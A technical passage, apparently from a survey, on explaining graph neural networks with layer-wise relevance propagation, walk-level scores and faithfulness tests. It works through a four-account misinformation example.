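The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' features and feeds the sum to a small multilayer network. LRP first applies its ordinary rules backwards through that network, which gives a relevance for each summed feature. It then divides each feature's relevance among the nodes that supplied that feature. In the four-account example, the relevance of A's first-layer value would first become 3 for flagged posts and −2 for corrections. B would then receive 1 of the 3 and C would receive 2, while A and C would each receive −1 for corrections, the same result as before. If a network takes the maximum over neighbours instead of a sum or mean, LRP usually gives all the relevance to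 the neighbour with the largest value, as Samek and colleagues do for pooling layers in image networks.

Networks for graphs with several kinds of links, like MuMiN's, usually have a separate weight matrix for each relation $r$ and add up the results:

$$h'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_r \sum_j a^{(r)}_{ij}\,h_j\,W^{(r)}\right)$$

Schnake and colleagues give a rule for spectral networks, which have the same form because they use several versions of the adjacency matrix, each with its own weights. Applied to relations, the share of neighbour $j$ is

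$$R_{jm\leftarrow ik} = \frac{\sum_r a^{(r)}_{ij}\,h_{jm}\,w^{(r)}_{mk}}{\sum_r\sum_{j'}\sum_{m'} a^{(r)}_{ij'}\,h_{j'm'}\,w^{(r)}_{m'k}}\;R(h'_{ik})$$

Leaving out the sum over $r$ in the numerator gives a separate relevance for each relation. This would be useful on a social network, where an account might follow another and also argue with it in replies. The two links could push the score in opposite directions, and the sum would show only their net effect.

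### The first versions for graphs

Several groups applied these ideas to GNNs in 2019. In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted excitation backpropagation, a close relative of LRP. They split a GCN layer into an averaging step and a small network applied to each node, and found a backward rule for each, much as in the derivation above. Their method ignores negative weights and starts from a probability of 1 for the class of interest instead of the logit. According to *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025), the method differs from LRP in that the scores it passes back through the network are probabilities. On the four accounts, it would give 0 for A, 0.27 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.4 for D. These are the z⁺ rule's scores divided by 5, so they show each account's share of the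 evidence but not the total amount.

Pope and colleagues classified graphs of two kinds. Some were molecules, with labels such as whether the substance can enter the brain. Others described photographs, with objects as nodes, and the model had to tell country from city or indoors from outdoors. The photograph data had many types of relations between objects, which the researchers merged into one. They noted that GCNs for several relation types exist and that their methods could be used with them.

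*Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers* (Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues, 2019) uses LRP itself. Its model classified sentences from medical abstracts by what they stated, such as a method or a result. Each sentence was a graph with words as nodes and grammatical dependencies as edges. The model gave each sentence one label, so this was also graph classification.

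The paper's most useful idea is to treat the adjacency matrix as part of the model, like one more layer with fixed weights, even though a GCN receives it as input along with the features. Schwarzenberg and colleagues point out that conservation would be hard to satisfy if both inputs received relevance, because the layer multiplies them together. With the matrix treated as fixed, all relevance ends up with the features, and the links only determine where it goes. The GCN derivation above uses the same approach. The drawback is that LRP takes the link weights as given, whether they come from the number of neighbours or, in a GAT, from attention.

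To make the z⁺ rule fit exactly, they also changed the model. They trained it without biases, prevented negative weights in the last layer and applied ReLU before the aggregation instead of after it, so that the aggregation never received negative numbers. The word embeddings at the input still contained negative values and needed a special rule. The classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.82 with these restrictions, but someone explaining an existing misinformation classifier can't retrain it this way.

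The researchers recorded the relevance of each word at every layer, and how much relevance each edge carried between layers. In one sentence about a trial with 116 patients, the last layer relied mostly on the words "total", "patients" and "116", and the earlier layers showed how the model had merged "total" and "patients" into "116". In the example with four accounts, the same procedure would show that B held 3 units of relevance in the first layer and had received 2 of them from D. To test the method, the researchers deleted edges and found that the classifier's performance fell much faster when they deleted the most relevant edges first.

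Schwarzenberg and colleagues mention two other papers from the same months that applied LRP to graph networks. Both dealt with node classification and examined the contributions of neighbours a few steps away from a central node. An explanation of a single account would take the same form.

### Graphs that change over time

Follows and reposts accumulate, and some models read a social network as a series of snapshots. Xie, Liu and Shen (2022), in *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation*, extended LRP to such a model. A GCN processes each snapshot, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) then updates a running state for every node. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate computed from the current snapshot and the old state:

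$$h_t = (1-u)\,h_{t-1} + u\,n$$

The gate $u$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much the model updates its state. The explanation method DGExplainer first passes relevance back through time. It divides the relevance of $h_t$ between the old state $h_{t-1}$ and the candidate $n$ in proportion to their gate-weighted values. If the old state is 0.6, the candidate 0.2 and the gate 0.5, these values are 0.3 and 0.1, so three quarters of the relevance goes to the old state. The candidate's quarter is then split between the current snapshot, the old state and the biases. The relevance that reaches a snapshot passes through its GCN by the two-step rule, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001.

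LRP assigns no relevance to the gates. Xie, Liu and Shen justify this by saying the gates depend only on the old state, but in their formulas the gates also depend on the current snapshot. This could matter for misinformation. If an account's sudden burst of activity made the model discard a long harmless history, LRP would credit the burst for the new candidate but not for opening the gate.

The researchers tested DGExplainer on predicting links, for example between Reddit communities or between Enron employees who emailed each other, and on predicting traffic at road sensors. None of the tasks was classifying accounts. On most of the six datasets, hiding the nodes that DGExplainer ranked most relevant changed the predictions more than hiding those ranked highest by two gradient methods. One of these was gradient times input. If the GCN uses ReLU, as GCNs usually do, DGExplainer and gradient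 times input are practically identical within each snapshot, because the GCN has no biases and $\epsilon$ is tiny, so DGExplainer's advantage over it must come mostly from the GRU. DGExplainer's explanations were not especially stable. When the researchers added 20 percent more edges at random, its explanations for one traffic dataset changed slightly more than those from either gradient method.

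Xie and colleagues rank the nodes by summing the absolute values of each node's feature relevances. Evidence for and against a prediction then counts the same, and the total no longer equals the score. Applied to the basic rule's results for the four accounts, this method would give A 1, B 2, C 6 and D 2. C would look three times as important as B or D, largely because it had shared a correction as well as two flagged posts.

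## Which routes through the network carry the influence?

In the four-account example, B, C and D each received a relevance of 2 for A's "spreader" score of 5. These equal scores don't show that D could reach A only through B, which matters to anyone who acts on the explanation. If a platform removed D, A's score would fall by 2, but removing B would also cut off D and lower A's score by 4, from 5 to 1.

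Node scores can't show which routes carry the influence because they record only where information entered the network. Schnake and colleagues point out that a high node score doesn't show whether the node matters by itself or because of its connections. Their method, GNN-LRP, therefore assigns relevance to walks. A walk lists the node where the information started and the node that held it after each layer. In the walk D→B→A, the first layer passed D's features to B, and the second passed B's value to A.

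### Why the score splits into walks

An image classifier receives its image once, at the first layer. A GNN uses its graph in every layer, so the link weights multiply each other. In the example, let $a_{AB}$ be the weight of the link from B to A, and so on. A's first-layer value is $a_{AB} + a_{AC} - a_{AA}$, B's is $a_{BB} + 2a_{BD}$, and C's is $a_{CC}$. The second layer multiplies each of these by the link that carries it to A. Multiplying out gives

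$$\text{logit} = a_{AB}a_{AA} + a_{AC}a_{AA} - a_{AA}^2 + a_{BB}a_{AB} + 2a_{BD}a_{AB} + a_{CC}a_{AC}$$

Each term is a walk with one link from each layer. Every link has weight 1, so the number in front of each term is that walk's score.

| Walk | Score | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A→A→A | −1 | A keeps its own features in both layers |
| B→A→A | 1 | A takes in B's features, then keeps them |
| C→A→A | 1 | A takes in C's features, then keeps them |
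| B→B→A | 1 | B keeps its own features, then passes them to A |
| C→C→A | 1 | C keeps its own features, then passes them to A |
| D→B→A | 2 | B takes in D's features, then passes them to A |

Schnake and colleagues prove that this works for any number of layers $T$, as long as the network has no biases and uses functions like ReLU. Near the actual input, the output is then a sum of terms with exactly $T$ link weights each. One consequence is that doubling every link weight in a two-layer network multiplies the score by four. They obtain the terms from a Taylor expansion in the link weights:

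$$R_{\mathcal B} = \frac{1}{\alpha_{\mathcal B}!}\,\frac{\partial^T f}{\partial a_1 \cdots \partial a_T}\;a_1 \cdots a_T$$

Here $f$ is the score, $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the links in the term, and $\alpha_{\mathcal B}!$ corrects for links that occur more than once. For the term $-a_{AA}^2$, the second derivative is −2, and dividing it by the correction, 2, gives −1.

This formula finds which links acted together but ignores their order, which can matter in deeper networks. If A and B followed each other, a three-layer network would have the walks A→A→B→A and A→B→A→A, which use the same three links. Walk scores distinguish these walks, so they show whether the exchange with B happened in the first two layers or the last two.

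Biases add terms with fewer links than a full walk, because these terms start at a bias rather than at an account's features. The earlier variant with a bias of 1 at every first-layer value has three such terms, $a_{AA}$, $a_{AB}$ and $a_{AC}$. They account for the 3 units of the logit that LRP could not attribute to any account.

### Computing the score of one walk

High-order derivatives are impractical to compute in a large network, so GNN-LRP goes backward one layer at a time. It first divides the target's logit among the links that enter the target in the last layer. It then takes the relevance of one of these links, treats it as a new quantity to explain, and divides it among the links that enter the sending node one layer below. For a GCN, the step from node $i$ down to feature $m$ of node $j$ is

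$$R_{jm \to i \to \cdots} = \sum_k \frac{a_{ij}\,h_{jm}\,\hat w_{mk}}{\sum_{j'}\sum_{m'} a_{ij'}\,h_{j'm'}\,\hat w_{m'k}}\;R_{ik \to \cdots}$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight as modified by the gamma rule. The formula is the rule for node scores without the sum over receiving nodes $i$. Node scores mix the relevance that comes back from all receivers, while a walk follows only one of them.

For D→B→A, the last layer assigns 3 of A's 5 units to B's value, and 2 of those 3 go back to D. When nodes have several features, the calculation must keep each feature's relevance separate until the end, because the next step down depends on which features received it. The walk's score is then the sum of the relevance across the starting node's features.

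The walk scores exactly equal the terms of the expansion only when $\gamma = 0$. For larger $\gamma$, Schnake and colleagues justify the rule by an approximation at each layer. In the example, setting $\gamma = 1$ in the first layer halves the score of B→A→A, so the scores of the walks that include B sum to 3.5 instead of 4, although removing B still lowers A's score by 4.

In practice, a program can get walk scores from automatic differentiation, much as it can for node scores. After each layer it applies a mask:

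$$H = Q \odot M + [Q]_{\text{const}} \odot (1 - M)$$

$Q$ is the layer's output, and the mask $M$ is 1 for the chosen node's features and 0 for all others. $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the software treats bracketed values as constants. The mask leaves every value unchanged but lets gradients flow only through the chosen node. To score D→B→A, the program lets gradients through B alone in the first layer. The gradient of A's logit with respect to the number of D's flagged posts is then 1, and multiplying it by that number, 2, gives a score of 2. The same backward pass gives the score for B→B→A. Leaving out one layer's mask sums the scores of walks through all nodes in that layer, and leaving out every mask gives ordinary node scores.

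### From walks to accounts, links and groups

Most readers need less detail than a list of walks, and the walks' relevances can be summed in several ways. Summing them by first node gives the earlier node scores, and summing them by middle node gives the first-layer relevances. The relevances of all walks that touch B add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is how far A's score falls without B. The same sum is 2 for both C and D, so B is twice as important as either.

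Links work the same way. The walks that use the link from B to A total 4, and those that use the link from D to B total 2. Deleting either link lowers A's score by exactly that amount. But each walk counts toward the total of every account and link it touches, so the totals don't add up to the logit and can't be read as shares of it.

For a group of accounts, Schnake and colleagues add up the walks that stay inside the group. The result estimates the score the model would give if only that group existed. Adding up node scores can give a very different answer:

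| Accounts kept | Sum of node scores | Sum of walks inside | Actual score of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C, D | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Without B, D's flagged posts can't reach A. The node scores still include 2 for D, while the walk scores leave it out. The walk scores are wrong only in the last row, where A's first-layer value would be negative and ReLU turns it into 0.

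Group scores can also isolate the joint effect of several accounts. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* does this by adding and subtracting the scores of overlapping groups. For B and D, with A as the target, the joint effect is $R_{ABD} - R_{AB} - R_{AD} + R_A = 3 - 1 + 1 - 1 = 2$, the score of D→B→A. The paper applies this method to a graph classifier that predicts whether molecules cause mutations. In one molecule, carbon and nitrogen atoms contributed strongly as a combination, as did nitrogen and oxygen. Single-atom scores could not reveal these joint contributions.

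In node classification, every walk ends at the account being explained, so a group that excludes this account always scores zero, however much it influenced the result. A more flexible score in the same paper multiplies a walk's relevance by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each step outside the group, and ignores walks that never enter it. For B alone, $\alpha = 0$ gives 0, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 1.25 and $\alpha = 1$ gives 4. Setting $\alpha = 1$ counts the full relevance of every walk that enters the group, so it estimates the effect of removing the group. In the paper's tests, the best $\alpha$ depended on the task.

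Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques*, warn that a relevant walk doesn't show which of its nodes, or which feature, made it relevant. They discuss this under node classification, though their exercise classifies whole graphs. The program can show what each feature contributed by reporting the contributions before adding them up. For example, C→C→A scores 1 because C's flagged posts contribute 2 and its correction −1. A walk's score can't be divided among its nodes this way, because their effects depend on each other. The 2 units of D→B→A come from D's posts and B's link to A together, and neither would have had any effect without the other.

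Schnake and colleagues computed walk scores for a GNN that labels sentences as positive or negative, a graph classification task in which words are nodes. The scores showed that the GNN combined "like" with the preceding "didn't", while a model that counted single words scored "like" as positive. They also showed that the GNN wrongly used the name "Hugh Grant" as evidence of a positive sentence and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence of a negative one. Averaging the scores over the whole dataset revealed another such name, "lewis", without anyone inspecting each sentence. A similar average over many labelled accounts might reveal that a misinformation classifier relies on a few well-known accounts.

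### How many walks there are

The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. If every account has 100 incoming connections, including its link to itself, 100 walks lead to a target in a one-layer network, 10,000 with two layers and a million with three. In the website network of Keßler and colleagues, the average site has 153 neighbours. If every site had that many, plus a link to itself, about 24,000 walks would lead to each site with two layers and 3.7 million with three.

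Computing node scores takes only one backward pass, however many walks there are. Scoring each walk separately, as GNN-LRP originally did, takes one pass per walk. Schnake and colleagues suggest several shortcuts, but these look less useful on social networks than on the graphs they studied.

One shortcut is to stop following a walk once its relevance falls below a threshold. This is risky when evidence conflicts, because a small total can hide large positive and negative walks that cancel out. Another is to score walks between groups of nodes first, and then look inside the groups that matter. Communities of accounts might make natural groups, but the same risk applies. A third is to process several nodes in one pass, provided no node sends information to more than one of them. This works well for images, where each position receives information only from nearby ones, and 49 passes were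 enough for each block of a large image network. In a social network, an account with 10,000 followers sends information to all of them, so no two of those followers could share a pass.

*FlowX* (2022) scores the same routes, which it calls message flows, without LRP. It approximates their Shapley values, a game-theory measure of how much each flow adds when combined with others, then refines the scores with a learning step. This method doesn't reduce the number of routes.

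### Scoring a whole group in one pass

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues removed much of this cost in two papers for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), in 2022 and 2023, which they posted to arXiv in May 2026. The 2022 paper, *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, computes the score of a group without listing its walks. It relies on the fact that $ac + ad + bc + bd$ equals $(a+b)(c+d)$, which needs one multiplication instead of four. The score of a group is a sum of products of this kind, so the program can add up the relevance at each node before moving to the next layer:

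$$R_{jm} = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_k \frac{a_{ij}\,h_{jm}\,\hat w_{mk}}{\sum_{j'}\sum_{m'} a_{ij'}\,h_{j'm'}\,\hat w_{m'k}}\;R_{ik}$$

This is the node rule, but the sum over receivers $i$ includes only members of the group $S$. The denominator still includes all nodes, because the group's members share the credit with accounts outside it. The group's score is the sum of its members' relevance after the last step. For the group A, B and D, the program starts with 5 units at A and passes 1 back to A's first-layer value and 3 to B's, ignoring C's. From A's 1 unit, it then passes −1 to A and 1 to B, and from B's 3 units, it passes 1 to B and 2 to D. The total is 3, as in the table.

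For a group of $|S|$ nodes and a network of $L$ layers, the work falls from about $|S|^L$ steps to about $L|S|^2$. With 100 accounts and three layers, that means 30,000 steps instead of a million. In code, the only change is a mask that lets gradients through the whole group instead of a single node. The authors timed both approaches on an ordinary processor, with groups of five nodes:

| Dataset | Average nodes per graph | Layers | Scoring walks separately | Single pass |
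|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif (artificial graphs) | 25 | 3 | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| BA-2motif | 25 | 5 | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| BA-2motif | 25 | 7 | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 18 | 3 | 4.2 s | 0.029 s |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 17 | 3 | 4.3 s | 0.027 s |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 10 | 3 | 316 s | 0.030 s |
| REDDIT-BINARY (online communities) | 430 | 5 | failed | 0.195 s |

The single pass was between 53 and about 14,500 times faster. It was also much faster than GNNExplainer and took about as long as a simple gradient heatmap. "Failed" means the program ran out of memory or took more than six minutes.

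These are all graph classification tasks. The Reddit graphs are the closest to a misinformation network, since their nodes are users and an edge means one user replied to another. The model had to tell question-and-answer communities from discussion communities. With about 498 edges for 430 users, the average user has 2.3 connections. The test is therefore better evidence about depth than about dense networks.

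The method also requires someone to choose which group to score. Twenty neighbours can form more than a million groups, and even at a fifth of a second each, scoring them all would take more than two days. The method works best when there is already a candidate group, such as accounts that a moderator suspects of coordinating.

### Searching for the strongest walks

When analysts don't know which walks to examine, finding the strongest ones directly is more useful. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) does this by adapting the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the most probable sequence of states in a chain. At each layer, the program stores only the best onward route from each point to the target. When it reaches the input, it picks the best starting point and follows the stored route.

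The search is exact for walks between single neurons, meaning individual features at individual nodes. A neuron-level walk's score is a product, so replacing the rest of a walk with a weaker route can never raise its score. This is true only if the factors are not negative, so the program searches by absolute value and discards negative walks later. To find the second-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by the step at which they first differ from the best one, and reuses the stored routes. On one 25-node graph, it found the top 100 neuron-level walks in 3.4 seconds. Checking every possible walk produced the same ranking but took more than three hours.

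The strongest neuron-level walk may not follow the strongest route between accounts. In the four-account example, three neuron-level walks tie at 2. One starts from D's flagged posts and goes through B. The other two start from C's flagged posts, with one going through C itself and the other through A's first-layer value. Including C's correction lowers both of C's walks to 1, which leaves D→B→A as the strongest route.

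Searching for walks between whole nodes is harder, because each score is a sum over many neuron-level walks. Suppose B can pass information to A through P or Q in a three-layer network. The route through P carries 5 units of relevance, all from one feature of B to which ten accounts contributed equally. The route through Q carries 4 units, all from another feature that B got entirely from D. The strongest walk is D→B→Q→A, with 4 units, while the best walk through P has only 0.5. But a program that keeps only one onward route for B will choose P, because 5 is more than 4, and miss the strongest walk.

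The node-level search, called AMP-ave, takes this shortcut. It works well if the features of a receiving node all draw on the sending node in similar ways, and Xiong and colleagues found that they mostly did in four datasets. When they compared the search with an exhaustive one on ten graphs from each dataset, it was generally accurate for the gamma rule with $\gamma$ of at least 0.2, but inaccurate for the basic rule, which is the rule whose walk scores exactly match the terms of the expansion. The search is not guaranteed to be accurate for either rule.

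*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* states a theorem that a program can find the strongest node-level walk exactly in networks without skip connections (links that bypass a layer). Its algorithm moves through the network as AMP-ave does but calculates the walk scores exactly. If it also keeps only one onward route per node, it would seem to fail on the example with P and Q too, so it is worth checking its results against an exhaustive search on a few small graphs.

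The 2023 paper gives these times on a laptop processor. BA-2motif is a graph classification task, and the infection dataset is a node classification task in which a four-layer GCN predicts who will catch a simulated disease.

| Task | BA-2motif, 25 nodes | Infection, 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, strongest walk | 0.003 s | 0.14 s |
| AMP-ave, top 25 walks | 0.12 s | 1.2 s |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 walks | 2.6 s | 86 s |
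| Integrated gradients for edges | 0.12 s | 0.51 s |
| GNNExplainer | 0.37 s | 61 s |
| Scoring every walk | 15.9 s | more than 10¹¹ s |

The last figure, more than 3,000 years, overstates the difficulty because it seems to cover all $10^{15}$ sequences of five people, whether or not links connect them. The infection graphs have only about 3,991 directed links for 1,000 people. If the links are spread evenly, each person has about four incoming links, or five with a self-link, so about $5^4 = 625$ walks of five people end at any one person. In a graph this sparse, a program could explain one prediction by following the links backward and scoring every walk.

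### Social networks with hubs

The fast methods are most valuable where accounts have many connections, but neither paper tests them on such a network. The largest graphs in the two papers are sparse and average 1,000 nodes. By comparison, Siddique and colleagues studied 24,340 accounts, and the largest version of MuMiN has almost two million users.

How much computation a hub adds depends on the direction of the links. Suppose A follows a celebrity with a million followers. In a standard GCN, information flows both ways along each link, so the celebrity's first-layer value draws on all million followers, and a two-layer network has a million walks to A through the celebrity. If information flows only from an account to its followers, the celebrity's value draws only on the accounts the celebrity follows, perhaps a few hundred. How the graph's links are directed can therefore matter more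 than which search algorithm is used.

The exact neuron-level search also needs a lot of memory, because it stores a number for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. For one layer of a model with 32 features per node, Xiong and colleagues estimate that it needs about a billion numbers on the infection graph, while AMP-ave needs about a million. With 24,340 accounts and four bytes per number, AMP-ave would need about 2.4 gigabytes for the table of links, which a laptop can handle, but the exact search would need about 2.4 terabytes per layer. These figures assume that the program stores an entry for every pair of accounts, linked or not. Storing only actual links would save most of the space, and a program explaining one account can ignore accounts too far away to affect it. The running time of the algorithm in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* already grows with the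 number of nodes and links rather than the number of pairs of nodes.

Even a perfect search for the top walks can understate a hub's influence. If a million walks through the celebrity share 3 units of relevance equally, each scores 0.000003. None would appear among the top 25 if 25 other walks scored 0.01 each, although the walks through the celebrity together carry far more relevance. A list of top walks should therefore include the share of the logit it covers. The group method suits hubs better. One pass gives the total relevance of all walks, another gives the total for those that avoid the hub, and the difference is the combined relevance of the walks that include it.

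Large graphs also increase the computation needed to run the GNN itself, and the usual remedy, sampling neighbours, reduces the number of walks too. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes models that sample a fixed number of neighbours at each layer. With ten sampled neighbours and a self-link per node, a three-layer network has at most 1,331 walks to a target, however many connections the accounts along the way have, and a program can score them all. But *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that sampling saves computation at the loss of some exactness, and that its randomness can make training less stable. If the model also samples when it makes predictions, a walk through a hub may appear in one run but not the next. It would then be sensible to repeat the prediction and its explanation several times before naming any account as part of the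 route.

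## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful to the model?

A list of the strongest walks is only useful if their scores describe what the model computes. This property is called faithfulness, and it doesn't depend on whether the model is right. If a model labels an account a spreader because of the language of its profile, a faithful explanation identifies the language as the reason, even if it is a poor one. There is no known correct explanation of a trained network to compare against, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly by deleting parts of the graph, planting a known signal in artificial data, or scrambling the model's weights. Each of these tests can reject a faithful explanation or accept an unfaithful one.

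### Deleting what an explanation marks as important

If an explanation picks out a set $S$ of accounts in a graph $G$, and $f$ is the logit, two common measures of fidelity are

$$\text{Fid}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = f(G) - f(S)$$

Fid⁺ measures how far the model's score falls when the explanation is deleted from the graph, and Fid⁻ measures how far it falls when only the explanation is kept. A good explanation has a high Fid⁺ and a low Fid⁻. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) describes the two measures as tests of necessity and sufficiency, respectively. *GraphFramEx* (2022) uses both to compare explanations of node classifiers, where the account being labelled has to stay in the graph throughout.

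In the four-account example, B, C and D each had a relevance of 2, so node scores can't choose between pairs of them. Deleting accounts can:

| Explanation of A's score of 5 | Fid⁺ | Fid⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 5 | 2 |
| B and D | 4 | 2 |
| C and D | 4 | 4 |

C and D make the worst pair because D can't reach A without B. Selecting all three accounts would give a perfect Fid⁺ of 5 and Fid⁻ of 0 but explain nothing. *BAGEL* (2022) makes the same point about explanations that include the full input. Fidelity is therefore comparable only between explanations of equal sparsity, which is the fraction of the input they leave out. Some papers instead use "sparsity" for the fraction that an explanation keeps, so a high value can mean either a small explanation or a large one.

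Papers also differ in whether they measure the change in the logit or in the probability. If A's "spreader" logit is 5 and the only other class has a logit of 0, the probability of "spreader" is 99.3 percent. Deleting C lowers the logit by 40 percent, to 3, but lowers the probability only to 95.3 percent, so a fidelity score based on probabilities would make C look almost irrelevant.

### Adding and removing accounts one at a time

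The result of a single deletion test depends on how many accounts the tester chooses to delete. Schnake and colleagues avoid this choice with node flipping, which they adapted from a test for image classifiers. The activation version starts from an empty graph and adds nodes in the order that, according to the explanation, should raise the model's output fastest. Its result is the average output over all steps, and higher is better. The pruning version starts from the full graph and removes nodes in the order that should change the output least. Its result is the average size of that change over all steps, and lower is better.

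For the four accounts, the activation test has to start with A. The walk scores rank B or C next, and A's score is 0, 1, 3 and then 5 as accounts join, an average of 2.25. The node scores are tied, so they also allow the order A, D, C, B, which gives A scores of 0, 0, 1 and 5, an average of only 1.5. In the pruning test, the walk scores give an average change of 2.75. The node scores also allow B to be removed first, which can raise the average to 3.5.

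Schnake and colleagues ran both tests on seven models. Three (a GCN, a GIN and a spectral network) learned to distinguish two kinds of artificial graph that differ in how new nodes attach to old ones. The fourth was a GCN that classified the sentiment of sentences. Two predicted properties of molecules, and the last was VGG-16, an image classifier, which they treated as a GNN on a grid. All seven made predictions about whole graphs, not single nodes. The table omits the two models that predicted molecular properties.

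| Test and model | Node scores from LRP | Walk scores, basic rule | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activation (higher is better)** | | | | | |
| Artificial graphs, GCN | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| Artificial graphs, GIN | 3.60 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Artificial graphs, spectral | 1.39 | 0.87 | 2.29 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 19.58 | 19.95 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
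| Images, VGG-16 | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | not run | 7.90 |
| **Pruning (lower is better)** | | | | | |
| Artificial graphs, GCN | 2.55 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 3.39 |
| Artificial graphs, GIN | 3.20 | 3.22 | 2.85 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Artificial graphs, spectral | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.22 | 2.61 | 3.77 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 21.16 | 20.72 | 20.12 | 20.37 | 22.89 |
| Images, VGG-16 | 6.67 | 7.78 | 6.05 | not run | 11.47 |

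GNN-LRP had the best result in 13 of the 14 comparisons, counting the molecules, where it was identical to walk scores from the basic rule. The exception was sentiment activation, where GNNExplainer scored higher, 20.23 to 20.05. That gap is tiny compared with the lead of almost five points that both methods had over a random order, but some of GNN-LRP's leads are also tiny, such as 2.72 to 2.65 over GNNExplainer on the artificial graphs with a GCN. The results have no error margins. The benchmark is good evidence that both methods find nodes that matter to the model, but weaker evidence that GNN-LRP finds them better.

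The design may also favour GNN-LRP. To decide which node to flip next, the researchers estimated each possible group's score by adding up the relevance inside it. This suits GNN-LRP's walk scores because they are terms of the logit. GNNExplainer's edge scores are mask settings, and their sum has no obvious meaning as an estimated logit. But Schnake and colleagues point out that choosing one node at a time can make walk methods look worse than they are, because two nodes that matter only together may each look useless alone.

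*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* repeated the two tests on molecules and sentences, again with graph classifiers. Its version of GNN-LRP beat GNNExplainer, a gradient heatmap and Grad-CAM in six of eight comparisons. This count uses the best setting of the discount $\alpha$ for every method, which a user explaining a new model wouldn't know in advance.

### Why removal and relevance can disagree

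A correctly computed explanation can still fail to predict the effect of a deletion. The next table compares the fall in A's score implied by the basic rule's relevances with the actual fall in the model's output. Node scores show where information entered the network, so the matching test sets an account's features to zero but still lets the account pass on information from others. For walk scores, the matching test deletes the account.

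| Accounts removed | Features set to zero: node scores | Model | Account deleted: walk scores | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B and D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C and D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Only the last row disagrees. With B and C deleted, the walk scores leave A with −1, but the model gives 0 because ReLU again turns A's first-layer value of −1 into 0. The explanation is still correct, because it describes the network before the deletion switched that neuron off. In a network with thousands of neurons, almost any deletion will switch some of them on or off, so a modest disagreement is normal and doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful.

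Comparing the wrong pair of columns creates a worse mismatch. Someone who deleted B and expected a fall of 2, its node score, would see a fall of 4 and might conclude that LRP had failed.

Deleting a link is also ambiguous, because a tester can either block the messages it carries or remove it from the graph, which in a GCN changes the weights of other links. In the chain A–B–C, giving B a thousand extra followers cuts A's contribution to C's score from 1/6 to 1/2006. If none of those followers has ever posted anything false, their messages to B are all zero, and blocking them changes nothing. Removing their links from the graph raises C's score back to 1/6, more than 300 times as much. LRP gives the followers zero relevance, which is correct for the first test but looks absurd in the second.

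Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They used integrated gradients to build two rankings of the links in each graph, one based on deleting links and one on blocking messages, and scored each ranking under both types of removal. The tests covered nine graph classification datasets and networks of two to five layers. For GIN, which adds up messages without weighting them by the number of links, the two types of removal gave the same results, as the researchers had proved they would. For GCNs and attention networks, how the rankings compared depended on the type of removal in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and model. In nine of those 10, each ranking scored better under the type of removal used to build it.

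The researchers did not test LRP. LRP takes link weights as given, so the fairer test of its scores is to block the messages sent along a link and leave the weights unchanged. Deleting the link shows what the model would predict if the tie had never existed, which a moderator may well care about more.

### Graphs unlike anything in training

A model's output on a graph with information removed may mean little if the model never saw such graphs in training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a checklist from 2026, lists this among the choices that papers on explanations often leave unstated. An account with every feature set to zero would have an age of zero days and no tweets, and if the features encode text, a row of zeros may not correspond to any text. The score might then fall because the account is unlike those in the training data, rather than because evidence was removed.

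A model trained on social-graph data like SCARLET's could learn that accounts with few recorded ties are not spreaders. Deleting almost any of an account's ties would then lower its spreader score, so even a random explanation would appear to have high fidelity.

This problem affects the evaluation of LRP more than LRP itself, which never runs the model on an altered graph. Researchers have proposed several repairs:

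- **Retraining.** *GInX-Eval* (2023) evaluates explanations on graphs that are no longer unfamiliar to the model, which Di Mauro and colleagues explain it does by retraining on the altered graphs. It also scores a random ranking, the planted answer and the planted answer turned upside down, which gives the results a scale.
- **Gentler changes.** Di Mauro and colleagues describe two later measures, Robust Fidelity (2024) and F-Fidelity (2025), that randomise or fine-tune the evaluation.
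- **A second model for evaluation.** *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predictions of missing links in knowledge graphs, scores its explanations with a separate model. This model stayed more accurate than the original when the researchers deleted links at random.
- **A sturdier stand-in.** *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a substitute model to cope with the partly weakened links that many explanation methods create.
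- **Varying instead of deleting.** BAGEL describes a measure that keeps the features in the explanation fixed and averages the prediction over possible values of the others.

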